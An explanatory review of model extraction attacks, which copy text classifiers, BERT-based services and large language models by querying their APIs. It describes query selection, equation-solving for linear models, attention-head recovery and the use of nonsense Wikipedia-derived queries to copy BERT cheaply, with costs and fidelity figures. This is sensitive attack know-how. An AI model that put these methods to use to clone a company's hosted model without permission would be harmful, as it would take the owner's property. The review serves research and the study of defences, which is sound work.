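# Copying language models through their APIs: from early text classifiers to BERT and large language models

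## What it means to copy a text model through its API

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and studying its outputs, without seeing inside it. The target is usually a commercial model. A company trains a text model and keeps the weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes, on its own servers. It sells access through an API, the interface through which a customer's program sends a text and receives an answer. Each answer reveals a little about the weights, and a customer who collects enough answers can train a second model to reproduce them.

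Companies guard these models closely. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, architecture or training data. Anyone with an account could still query the model. In this report, the company's model is called the target, and the model built to imitate it is called the copy. Researchers use many other names for the copy. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) collected a dozen, including substitute, surrogate, student, clone and knockoff.

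### What a hosted model returns, and how answers become a copy

How much an API's answer reveals about a model depends on its form. A sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, might return only a hard label, such as "positive", or add a probability, such as 0.924. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank the forms of output from the label alone, through scores for some or all of the classes, up to the logits. Logits are the raw scores a model computes before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. In general, the higher an API's output is in this ranking, the easier the model is to copy.

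A language model that writes text is also, in effect, a classifier. Its classes are tokens, the words and word-pieces of its vocabulary (about 100,000 of them for GPT-4). It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so a generated answer of 200 tokens is a sequence of 200 hard labels. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities behind each choice, but only for the few most likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned logits for the whole vocabulary. *Caliber* (2026) still lists top-k log-probabilities, those of the k most likely tokens, among the outputs that production language-model APIs expose.

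The attack itself is a loop that any machine-learning student would recognise. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, split it into writing queries, recording the answers and training on the pairs. With T(x) for the target's answer to input x and C(x) for the copy's, it comes to this:

```
collect   D = { (x₁, T(x₁)), ..., (x_N, T(x_N)) },   with N ≤ B
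choose    the model C that minimises   Σ L( C(x), T(x) )   over the pairs in D
```

B is the query budget, the largest number of queries the attacker can afford or the service allows. L is a loss, a number that grows as the two models' answers differ more. Suppose the target gives a review a 0.924 chance of being positive and the half-trained copy gives it 0.6. Training adjusts the copy's weights until its figure approaches 0.924. If the attacker sees only the hard label, the same procedure pushes the copy's figure towards 1, so the copy doesn't reproduce the target's uncertainty.

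### Neighbouring practices

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers often use it on their own models, usually to get a small, cheap model (the student) from a large one (the teacher). Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, note that distillation research commonly assumes full access to the teacher and to its original training data. An extraction attacker has neither, and has no permission. But the versions of distillation that use only the teacher's finished outputs work just as well for an outsider. *DistillGuard* (2026) observes that copying a large language model this way takes standard fine-tuning tools and no knowledge of the target's architecture.

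Copying a model through its API is different from stealing the file that holds its weights, which *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) classes as direct model theft. Someone who steals the file has the model itself and needs no queries. An extraction attacker works without the file and gets only an approximation, whose quality depends on the query budget.

It is less clear whether extracting training data counts as copying a model. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and well-chosen prompts can make them reproduce it. Zhao and colleagues count this as a form of model extraction, reasoning that the training data are the source of what the model has learned. This classification seems unhelpful both to attackers who want a copy of the model and to defenders. Extracting training data yields documents rather than a working model, and an attacker can build a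 good copy without recovering any training examples.

### Three families of text model

As new kinds of text models have appeared, attackers have begun to target them. Oliynyk and colleagues trace this progression from simple recurrent networks to BERT and then to large language models, and each step changed what an attacker starts with.

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary, its internal state, from each token to the next. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with added gates that control what the state keeps and drops, which helps on longer texts. Developers usually trained text classifiers built on these networks from scratch for one task, except perhaps for the word vectors at the input. An attacker's copy had to learn nearly everything from the target's answers.

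Google released BERT in 2018. It is a transformer, a network built around attention, which lets each token draw on the others to varying degrees. Google trained it on a large body of general text and published the weights. A company could download BERT, add a small output layer and fine-tune the whole model (train it a little further) on its own labelled examples of the task. The attacker could also start from BERT, so the copy would begin with the same knowledge of language as the target.

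Large language models are mostly transformers too, trained on far more text to predict the next token. Their answers are text, which can be used directly to train another model. Their last step converts the internal state to token scores with a single matrix multiplication, which is simple enough that token probabilities can reveal the matrix.

### Accuracy, fidelity and equivalence

A copy can be good in more than one sense. Jagielski and colleagues separate an attacker bent on theft, who wants a model that does the job, from one doing reconnaissance, who wants a stand-in on which to prepare further attacks against the target. The thief cares about accuracy, the chance that the copy gives the correct answer:

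```
accuracy = Pr [ argmax C(x) = y ],   for (x, y) drawn from the task's data
```

Here y is the correct class and argmax picks out the class with the highest probability. The scout cares about fidelity, the chance that the copy gives the target's answer, right or wrong:

```
fidelity = Pr [ argmax C(x) = argmax T(x) ],   for x drawn from a chosen set of inputs
```

Researchers estimate accuracy and fidelity by counting how often the copy's answers on a test set are correct and how often they match the target's. If the target makes mistakes on that set, a copy can't score perfectly on both. Suppose the target classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly. A copy that also gets 90 right, but gets a different ten wrong, has 90% accuracy and only 80% fidelity, because the two models disagree on twenty reviews. A copy that got all 100 right would have 90% fidelity.

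Functional equivalence is stricter than either, because it requires C(x) = T(x) for every possible input, probabilities included. Two functionally equivalent models can still have different weights. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out doesn't change the network's output, so no query can tell the two versions apart. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that behave unusually on only a tiny fraction of inputs, so an attacker may need exponentially many queries to find those inputs. These networks are a worst case, and real models need not resemble them.

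In a more telling experiment on ordinary training, they trained copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothing, giving the attacker the target's own training images and its answers to them. Fidelity on test images was 93.4%. Matching the target's random starting weights and order of examples raised it only to 93.7%. On images of random noise, agreement was around 60%. These are small image models, so the figures do not transfer to text, but the cause of the disagreement, randomness in training, is general. The noise result also shows how much a fidelity score depends on the inputs used to measure it.

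### From spam filters to equation solving

The idea goes back at least to *Adversarial Learning* (2005), in which Lowd and Meek studied how a spammer could learn about a mail filter by sending test messages to an account behind it and seeing which ones the filter blocked. Their filters were linear, meaning that each word has a weight and the filter blocks a message when the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. For features that can take any numerical value, they gave an efficient method of approximating all the weights, up to a common scale, from yes-or-no answers. For features that are only present or absent, as words are, they proved that finding even the signs of the weights is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method and most computer scientists expect none.

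The spammer, though, needed only a message that got through with few changes, not the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds one with at most twice the minimum number of changes. On two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, it came within 17% of the minimum more than half the time. But with a list of 23,000 words to try, the median run took 119,000 queries against one filter and 261,000 against the other.

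In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) turned to copying the model itself. They noticed that commercial services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML returned precise probabilities, not just yes-or-no answers. For logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, these probabilities are enough to solve for every parameter.

A simple sentiment classifier might count two words. Each "good" adds 2 to the score, each "bad" subtracts 3, and a constant term, the bias, adds 0.5. The model converts the score s into a probability of "positive" by the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An attacker who knows the form of the model but none of the three numbers can recover them with three queries. The attacker can calculate the score from each probability, because s equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

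| Text sent | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.622 | 0.5 | bias = 0.5 |
| "good" | 0.924 | 2.5 | weight of "good" = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| "bad" | 0.076 | −2.5 | weight of "bad" = −2.5 − 0.5 = −3 |

Rounding the probabilities to three decimals introduces almost no error, since solving exactly with the rounded figures gives 0.498, 2.000 and −2.996. Hard labels would provide much less information. The three answers would be positive, positive and negative, and each would give an inequality where the probability gave an equation. No number of hard labels could determine the scale of the parameters, because doubling all three leaves every label unchanged.

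In general, a model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so copying it takes d + 1 queries, however many examples its owner trained it on. Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions for a range of public data sets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the targets on every input tested. At Google's prices, each extraction would have cost under $0.10. They then trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's live service to stand in for a victim's, and copied one in 70 seconds with 650 queries. Using labels alone, they could still match targets on more than 99% of inputs, but some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as with probabilities.

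### Why the equations do not carry over to deep text models

This method works because the model's output is a weighted sum passed through a single function that can be inverted. Adding a hidden layer makes the equations nonlinear, and no formula gives their solution. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used gradient descent, the same process of trial and adjustment that trains networks, which can settle on a model that does not quite match the original. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, they needed 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, to reach 99.96% agreement on test data. At that rate, the smaller standard version of BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, would require 550 million queries, and there is little reason to think that the method would still converge.

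Exact methods for deeper networks, including one by Jagielski and colleagues, change an input in tiny steps along a line and look for the kink in the output where a ReLU unit switches on. Text doesn't allow such steps because tokens are discrete, with nothing between "good" and "great". (Discrete inputs were not a problem in the word-counting example, because two points determine a straight line.) Carlini and colleagues list discrete inputs among the reasons exact recovery had not scaled to production language models, along with the models' size, the limited precision of their outputs, and components such as attention that the methods could not handle.

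There has since been some progress on the last of those obstacles. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) showed how to recover a single attention head, one unit of the attention operation, using essentially the same log-odds trick. When the input is a single vector, it receives all the attention, so the result reveals how the head converts vectors into output. With two vectors, the way the head divides attention between them follows the same S-shaped curve as logistic regression, so inverting the curve yields a linear equation. The method takes about d² queries for vectors of length d. But transformers use many heads side by side, and the researchers proved that in this case different parameter settings can produce exactly the same function.

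In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) get around this by recovering only the combinations of parameters that affect the output, which works under some conditions on the attention heads. They extracted a complete transformer block, including attention, with just over a million parameters, using fewer than half as many queries as parameters. Even at the coarse 16-bit precision common in deployed models, the copy's outputs were off by less than 1%.

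That is far more than 2,225 unknowns, but the experiment was very different from an attack on a text API. It used a single synthetic block, whereas a deployed model stacks dozens. The attacker knew the block's architecture, could submit any vectors of real numbers within a size limit, and saw the full output vector. A customer of a text service sends tokens and gets back tokens, with a few probabilities at best. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, and the newer work doesn't overturn that judgment for models behind a text interface. Someone who wants a whole working copy of a deep text model therefore has to train one and choose which texts are worth paying to send to the target.

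## Choosing queries: the first attacks on text classifiers

Every text an attacker sends costs money or counts against a limit. In 2018 DatumBox, a company offering text analysis through an API, gave free users 1,000 calls a day, so an attacker who wanted 10,000 labels had to wait ten days or pay. Unlabelled text is free and practically endless. The early attacks on text classifiers therefore focused mostly on how to choose which items from a large pile of text to send to the target on a small budget.

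### Copying a live service with tweets

The earliest of these attacks did not select its queries. In *How to Steal a Machine Learning Classifier with Deep Learning* (2017), Shi, Sagduyu and Grushin sent Reuters news articles to two conventional text classifiers, a naive Bayes model and a support vector machine, and trained a neural network on the labels they returned. After 859 articles, the network disagreed with naive Bayes on about 2.1% of new articles and with the support vector machine on about 2.6%. Neither conventional model could reproduce a neural network in the same way. The error rates were low partly because the attacker's queries and the test articles came from the same collection.

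In *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018) attacked a real service, DatumBox's subjectivity classifier, which labels a text as subjective or objective. They knew neither its algorithm nor its training data. They queried it with tweets and used its labels to train a small feedforward network as a copy, whose only input was counts of the 2,000 most common words. The copy disagreed with DatumBox on about 13% of other tweets when trained on 5,000 labelled tweets, and on about a third when trained on 100. Random guessing would disagree on about half.

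To improve the copy with few queries, the researchers used active learning, which uses a partly trained model to choose its next training examples. Their copy gave each tweet a score, and a threshold of 0.17 separated the two labels. They ran new tweets through the copy, sent DatumBox only those that scored close to the threshold, since the copy probably already labeled the others correctly, and retrained it on the answers. This method selected 1,007 of 2,000 candidates. Adding them to the original 100 training tweets reduced the copy's disagreement with DatumBox to about 19%, while a copy trained on the same number of random tweets stayed at 31%.

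The test set had only 100 tweets, so the gain amounts to 12 tweets. The random baseline also did no better with 1,107 labels than with 324, which is odd because 5,000 random labels clearly helped in the earlier experiment. And Shi and colleagues describe choosing the network's settings to minimise disagreement on test data, which makes any result look better than it should. Choosing the queries probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much.

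In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019) also started from 100 labelled tweets and used a generative adversarial network to produce more training examples. Such a network consists of two networks trained against each other, a generator that turns random noise into artificial examples and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Here the generator produced labelled feature vectors rather than readable tweets, and the researchers added these to the copy's training data without calling DatumBox again.

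| Real examples | Generated examples | Disagreement with DatumBox |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 45.0% |
| 100 | 50 | 31.2% |
| 100 | 100 | 27.4% |
| 100 | 200 | 28.4% |
| 100 | 300 | 31.8% |

With 3,000 real labels and no generated examples, the figure was 25.8%, so 100 artificial examples seem to help nearly as much as 2,900 real ones, which would be surprising if true.

The generator had learned about DatumBox's model only from the same 100 labels, so its output could make training smoother but could not add new information about that model. The starting disagreement of 45% was also unusually high, since 100 real labels had given about 33% with the same service in the active-learning experiment. Beyond 100 generated examples, the copy got worse again. Shi and colleagues attributed this to wrong labels, because the generator labels each example itself and DatumBox might have labeled it differently.

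### A pool of Wikipedia sentences

Both DatumBox attacks used tweets as queries and tested the copy on tweets. In *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied a harder case, in which the attacker knows the target's classes but has no text of the kind its owner trained it on. Every query comes from WikiText-2, a public collection of Wikipedia articles, which they cut into about 89,000 sentences for training. The targets classify film reviews, news and questions, and return only hard labels. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) published a revised version, *ActiveThief*, at the AAAI conference.

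Their method is pool-based active learning. The learner starts with a large fixed pool of unlabelled examples, ranks them all, and pays for labels only on the ones it picks. The main alternative is query synthesis, where the learner makes up its inputs. Tramèr and colleagues had tried that in 2016, inventing inputs close to the copy's decision boundary, but against neural networks it did hardly better than inventing them at random. Real sentences have the advantage of resembling text the target's owner might have trained it on.

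In the notation used earlier, with T for the target, C for the copy and B for the query budget, the loop runs as follows:

```
set aside     0.2 B random texts, labelled by T, for checking C during training
start         send 0.1 B random texts to T
repeat 10×    train C from scratch on the labelled texts
              run C on every text in the pool that has no label yet
              pick 0.07 B of them and send those to T
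finish        train C once more on everything
```

With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attacker sets aside 2,000 for checking, 1,000 to start and 700 for each round. Running the copy over the whole pool uses no queries, because the copy is on the attacker's own machine.

Pal and colleagues compared three ways of picking the next batch of text. Random selection ignores the copy and is the baseline. Uncertainty selection takes the texts with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the copy spreads its probability over the classes:

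```
H(x) = − Σ Cⱼ(x) ln Cⱼ(x),   summed over the classes j
```

K-center selection aims for variety. It treats the copy's probabilities for a text as coordinates and picks the text that is farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour:

```
next text = the x in the pool that maximises   min ‖C(x) − C(z)‖²   over labelled texts z
```

The chosen text then counts as labelled, and the search starts again for the next one.

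Suppose a target sorts news into sport, business and world affairs, and the attacker can afford two more queries. The pool has four sentences left. The attacker has paid for one label so far, on a sentence to which the copy gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. (The sentences and numbers are invented.)

| Sentence in the pool | Sport | Business | World | Entropy | Squared distance from the labelled sentence |
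|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The club won the cup in 1978. | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| The stadium was sold to a bank. | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| The species lives in mountain streams. | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| The government signed the treaty. | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1.51 |

The entropy for the stadium sentence is −(0.48 ln 0.48 + 0.48 ln 0.48 + 0.04 ln 0.04), or 0.83. The maximum for three classes is ln 3, about 1.10, and the species sentence almost reaches it. Uncertainty selection therefore sends the species and stadium sentences. K-center selection first sends the treaty sentence, because no labelled sentence is near it, and then the species sentence. The copy already classifies the treaty sentence with 92% confidence, so querying it is useful mainly if the copy is wrong.

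The species sentence isn't news, so a human annotator would have no correct label for it. The target classifier still assigns it a label, which gives the attacker information about how the target behaves. This is one way extraction differs from ordinary active learning. However, such information may not help the copy classify real news.

A known weakness of uncertainty selection is that it can fill a batch with near-duplicates from the same region of uncertainty. For image models, Pal and colleagues addressed this by combining k-center with a method that selects images close to the copy's decision boundary, measured by how small a change to the image flips the copy's answer. They did not use this method for text, where it is hard to make a small enough change.

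### How close the copies came

Pal and colleagues measured agreement (fidelity) on the target's own test set, which the attacker never saw. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains whole reviews; both are labelled positive or negative. AG News contains news sorted by topic, and QC, which appears only in the 2019 preprint, contains questions sorted into six types. The table gives agreement in per cent.

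| Task | Random, 10,000 queries | Uncertainty, 10,000 | K-center, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 | Uncertainty, 30,000 | K-center, 30,000 | Whole pool, 89,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 76.5 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| IMDB | 71.7 | 73.5 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 86.4 |
| AG News | 74.5 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 90.1 |
| QC | 53.0 | 58.6 | 56.8 | 60.4 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 77.8 |

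Wikipedia works strikingly well as a source of queries. The attacker had only encyclopedia sentences, few of which express an opinion, and still got a copy that agreed with the target on more than four in five IMDB reviews. These reviews average 237 tokens, according to Pal, Gupta and colleagues in *Supplementary material for ActiveThief*.

Selection adds less. At 30,000 queries, k-center beats random choice by 1.6 to 3.7 points on three of the tasks and by 11.4 on QC. On AG News, k-center reached 84.2% agreement with 20,000 queries, a third fewer than random choice needed. But the results are noisy. On IMDB, agreement under random selection fell from 78.8% to 74.7% when the budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000 queries. More data shouldn't make a copy worse, so this drop comes from chance, and it is as large as most of the gains from selection. The gains are still believable because they are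 consistent across four tasks and five budgets, with random selection never coming first.

The preprint's headline figure for text, a 2.11-fold improvement over random noise, needs some unpacking. The noise consisted of words drawn at random, and 100,000 such queries gave copies that agreed with the target on 21.6% of questions in QC and 35.5% of items in AG News. On IMDB the figure was 53.2%, close to coin-tossing. On MR, however, it was 75.8%, so the improvement there was only 1.11-fold and the average owes most of its size to QC and AG News. For images, Pal and colleagues found that noise fails because the target gives almost all of it the same label. One digit classifier called 96% of its noise images a six, which teaches a copy very little about the other nine digits. (Against BERT, nonsense text turned out to be much more useful, as the next section describes.)

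The form of the answer may matter more than the choice of query. When Pal and colleagues also let the attacker see full probabilities, agreement with a traffic-sign classifier after 10,000 queries rose from 72.7% to 86.9%. With the same number of queries, the best selection method had improved on random choice by five points. They tested full probabilities only on image models, and there is no equivalent experiment for text.

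### Which text models Pal and colleagues copied

Later papers disagree about which type of network was attacked. Krishna and colleagues, who attacked BERT soon afterwards, describe the text models of 2019 as one-layer convolutional networks. Oliynyk and colleagues cite the 2020 paper as an attack on simple recurrent networks. Both descriptions have a basis, but almost all of the evidence concerns convolutional networks.

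The 2019 preprint uses a convolutional network designed by Yoon Kim, rather than a recurrent model, for both the target and the copy. The network slides 300 small filters along the text. Each filter responds to a pattern in three, four or five consecutive words, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response. It therefore detects telling phrases but largely ignores where they occur. The attacker knew the target's architecture and used it for the copy. The target started with ready-made word vectors, while the copy had to learn its own from the target's labels.

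*ActiveThief* adds a recurrent network with a single layer of 64 gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. This network appears in one comparison, meant to show what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong architecture. In that comparison, the attacker labelled the entire pool. The results for selected queries are identical to two decimal places in both versions of the paper, so they come from the convolutional network.

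In that comparison, a GRU copy agreed with a GRU target on 89.1% of MR, 90.2% of IMDB and 93.0% of AG News. A convolutional copy of the same target agreed on 84.8%, 87.1% and 91.0%, so guessing the wrong architecture lowered agreement by about two to four points. When the target was convolutional, the wrong guess sometimes gave a better copy. On AG News, a GRU copy reached 92.6% agreement, while a convolutional one reached 90.1%. Small recurrent text classifiers can evidently be copied with 89,000 queries, which would take about three months at DatumBox's free rate. Neither version tested whether careful selection would reduce that number.

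### Copying an LSTM from its intermediate answers

In the other early work on recurrent networks, *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks*, Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara (2020) examined whether the networks' step-by-step operation gives an attacker an extra advantage. They copied an LSTM into a simple recurrent network without gates. Their tasks were recognising handwritten digits and predicting air quality, neither of which involved text.

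For the digits, Takemura and colleagues fed each image to the LSTM one row of pixels at a time, and the LSTM returned scores for the ten digits after each of the 28 rows. The attacker had some labelled images and could use them to check how accurate these early predictions were. Accuracy began to climb at step 21 and passed 90% after step 26. The researchers call a step with accurate predictions a leaky time, because an attacker can train on the target's output at that step without waiting for the final prediction.

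The attacker trained the copy on true labels first and then on the target's scores, converted into probabilities by a softmax with temperature:

```
softmax_T(k) = e^(aₖ/T) / Σ e^(aᵢ/T)
```

Here aₖ is the logit for class k, and T is now the temperature rather than the target. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities. If the logits for "7", "1" and "4" are 6, 2 and 0, the results are:

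| Temperature | "7" | "1" | "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

At T = 1 the copy learns little except that the image is a seven, but at T = 4 it also learns that the target gives "one" a higher probability than "four". A hard label omits this ranking of the wrong answers. To use a higher temperature, an attacker needs the logits or the full set of probabilities.

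With T = 16, the copy reached 97.5% accuracy, against 97.3% for the target, although the attacker held only 20% of the training images. The 0.2-point gap is 20 images in a test set of 10,000, so it is safer to say that the copy matched the target than that it did better. The attacker's 20% was 11,000 correctly labeled images from the same dataset, which are enough on their own to train a network to recognize digits fairly well. Accuracy dropped quickly with fewer images. A simple recurrent copy reached 90.3% with 1,375 images, and an LSTM copy reached the same score with only 500.

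For air quality, the LSTM took 72 hours of measurements and predicted six values for the next hour. Because these outputs are quantities rather than classes, a softmax doesn't apply, so Takemura and colleagues instead added a penalty to the copy's loss whenever its error was not smaller than the target's by a set margin. They scored both models by R², the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for. The target, trained on ten months of data, scored 89.9%, and a copy trained on three months scored 87.2%. But when the attacker's data ran from July to September, training on the true values gave poor results, and using the target's answers did not fix this.

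Much of this may not carry over to text classifiers. A sentiment API normally returns one answer for the whole review, so it has no intermediate scores to exploit, and Takemura and colleagues say that an attacker who saw only the final answer could not have reached 97.5%. Their attacker also has thousands of correctly labelled examples and access to logits, which is far more than an attacker with Wikipedia and hard labels has.

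For recurrent text classifiers, the only remaining evidence is the six agreement figures for the GRU in *ActiveThief*. The wider literature doesn't fill the gap. Oliynyk and colleagues collected 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, of which 47 deal with image classifiers, and describe the rest as scattered. The evidence for convolutional text classifiers is much stronger. An attacker with public text, hard labels and 30,000 queries could get a copy that agreed with the target on 72% to 87% of inputs, depending on the task.

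## Starting from a pretrained model: copying BERT services

A copy that starts from random weights has to learn what words mean from the target's labels, and the attacker pays for every label. An attacker who starts from BERT gets that knowledge free. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) used this advantage to copy BERT models for four tasks. They sent the models text that was mostly gibberish, and the most expensive attack cost about $500.

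They fine-tuned the targets themselves, to stand in for commercial services. Most were BERT-large, the bigger of the two versions Google first released. It passes a text through 24 transformer layers and produces a vector for each token, a list of 1,024 numbers that depends on the whole text. The small output layer that a developer adds converts these vectors into class scores. The attacker fine-tunes in the same way as the owner, but with different labels:

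```
target = published BERT weights + a new random layer,  trained on the owner's labelled examples
copy   = published BERT weights + a new random layer,  trained on the target's answers
```

For a task with two classes, the new layer has about 2,000 weights, while BERT-large has about 340 million. Fine-tuning shifts the 340 million as well, so the attacker starts near the target's weights rather than at them. (Computing the last layer exactly is a separate attack, which a later section covers.)

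### Making queries out of Wikipedia

The attacker in these experiments has neither the owner's data nor similar text. Krishna and colleagues wrote two query generators that need only WikiText-103, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. The RANDOM generator strings together words from the collection's vocabulary. The WIKI generator starts from a real sentence or paragraph. For tasks that use single sentences or sentence pairs, it then replaces every word outside the 10,000 most common with a random common one, which garbles the text.

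One RANDOM query for the sentiment classifier read "circumstances meet via novel. tries 1963, Society". The target rated it 99.45% positive.

Tasks with two inputs needed more care. In MNLI, a standard data set for language inference, the model classifies whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The target almost always predicts "neutral" or "contradiction" when the two sentences have nothing in common, and usually predicts "entailment" when the hypothesis is the premise with its words shuffled. Either kind of pair provides too little variety for the copy to learn from, so Krishna and colleagues made each hypothesis by replacing three random words of the premise. With ordinary Wikipedia sentences as premises, the copy's accuracy was 52.0% using unrelated pairs, 56.1% using shuffled pairs and 76.0% using three replaced words. Using only common words raised it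 to 77.8%.

SQuAD is a reading test in which the model picks out the answer to a question from a paragraph. Here the generator drew 5 to 15 words from the paragraph, put a word such as "what" or "when" in front and added a question mark. A paragraph about the actor Seth Rogen's films led to this query:

> What's a Hears co-wrote Sausage Aliens, done which co-wrote!, Express, partner End,?

The target's answer was "Superbad", the title of one of the films. Without the opening word and the question mark, the score of a copy trained on WIKI paragraphs fell from 86.1 to 81.7, and the score of a RANDOM copy fell from 79.1 to 71.0.

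### Results on four tasks

Those SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one. F1 combines precision P, the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, with recall R, the share of the correct answer's words that the model found:

```
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

If the correct answer is "heavy rainstorm in November" and the model returns "heavy rainstorm", then P = 1, R = 0.5 and F1 = 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

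In the main experiment, the attacker sent as many queries as the owner had training examples. SST-2 contains short extracts from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, each about a paragraph. The costs are estimates based on Google Cloud's prices. Google sold no service for the last three tasks, so Krishna and colleagues assumed one would cost about as much as sentiment analysis or entity analysis. Each pair of figures gives the copy's accuracy and then its agreement with the target, in per cent (F1 for SQuAD).

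| Task | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | RANDOM copy | WIKI copy | WIKI copy, hard labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 / 92.8 | 91.4 / 94.9 | 91.3 / 94.2 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 / 80.4 | 77.8 / 82.2 | 77.1 / 80.9 |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 | not tested |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | failed to learn | 66.8 / 72.5 | 66.0 / 73.0 |
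| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | not tested | 72.7 / 84.7 | not tested |

The most impressive result was on SQuAD, where the attacker spent about $115 to get a copy that scored 86.1, compared with the target's 90.6, even though none of the questions used to train the copy made sense.

The copy's 66.8% on BoolQ is much weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. The copy closed only a third of the gap between that baseline and the target's 76.1%. With fifty times as many queries, it closed about three-quarters of the gap. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a yes or no carries too little information for such a complicated task, or that the target's answers were wrong too often to be good training data.

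Returning only hard labels lowered the copies' accuracy by 0.1 to 0.8 points, so a BERT service gains very little protection by hiding its probabilities. In Pal and colleagues' experiment with traffic signs, by contrast, full probabilities had raised agreement by 14 points.

Krishna and colleagues also trained targets on fractions of the real data, so we can compare queries with real labelled examples. On SQuAD, a tenth of the real data gave 84.1, while the copy needed five times as many queries, half the size of the full data set, to reach 83.8. On MNLI, about 39,000 real examples gave 81.9%, while the best copy reached only 79.7% after nearly two million queries. On SST-2, 6,700 real labels gave 90.4%, slightly better than the RANDOM copy's score with 67,349 queries. BERT learns sentiment from very few examples, so a copy's high score on that task is weak evidence of how much it took from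 the target.

### Why gibberish works

One possible explanation is that nonsense queries have a hidden meaning that any competent reader, human or machine, would understand. Krishna and colleagues tested this in several ways, all on SQuAD.

They first trained five targets on the same data, changing only the random seed, and compared their answers. On real test questions the five agreed closely, with an average F1 of 90.4. The average fell to 53.0 on WIKI queries and 41.2 on RANDOM queries. A target's answers to nonsense questions evidently depend largely on the random seed used in training.

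Some nonsense questions did get the same answer from all five targets, and these made better training data. Krishna and colleagues took a pool of queries ten times the size of the original training set and ranked them by how well the five targets agreed. Copies trained on the highest-ranked queries consistently beat copies trained on random ones, which beat copies trained on the lowest-ranked ones, and the gap was widest for small training sets. An attacker with only one target can't rank queries this way. The researchers suggested measuring agreement among several copies instead but left that to future work.

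People usually could not find the answers that all five targets agreed on, though they should have been able to if those answers followed from some meaning in the questions. Three graduate students answered twenty such WIKI questions and matched the targets' answer exactly 23% of the time. A second group of three managed 22% on RANDOM questions. On real SQuAD questions the figure was 77%. The annotators said they had looked for names close to words that the question shared with the paragraph. The samples are small, but the difference is large enough to rule out that the queries make ordinary sense.

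The last control removed the pretraining. It used QANet, a question-answering network whose 1.3 million parameters start out random, together with ready-made word vectors called GloVe.

| Questions | Answers | BERT-large | QANet with GloVe | QANet without GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real | human | 90.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| real | target's | not tested | 79.5 | 70.3 |
| WIKI | target's | 86.1 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
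| RANDOM | target's | 79.1 | 55.9 | 43.2 |

With real questions, QANet learned as much from the target's answers as from human ones, so it was able to learn from BERT. With WIKI questions it fell by about 21 points, while BERT fell by only 4.5. The size of the drop makes pretraining the most likely reason that gibberish works on BERT, although the two networks also differ in size and design, and a BERT-large with random starting weights would have been a cleaner comparison. A pretrained copy already represents how words relate to each other, so the queries only have to train it to connect a question with part of a paragraph, and jumbled words from the paragraph seem to be enough to do this.

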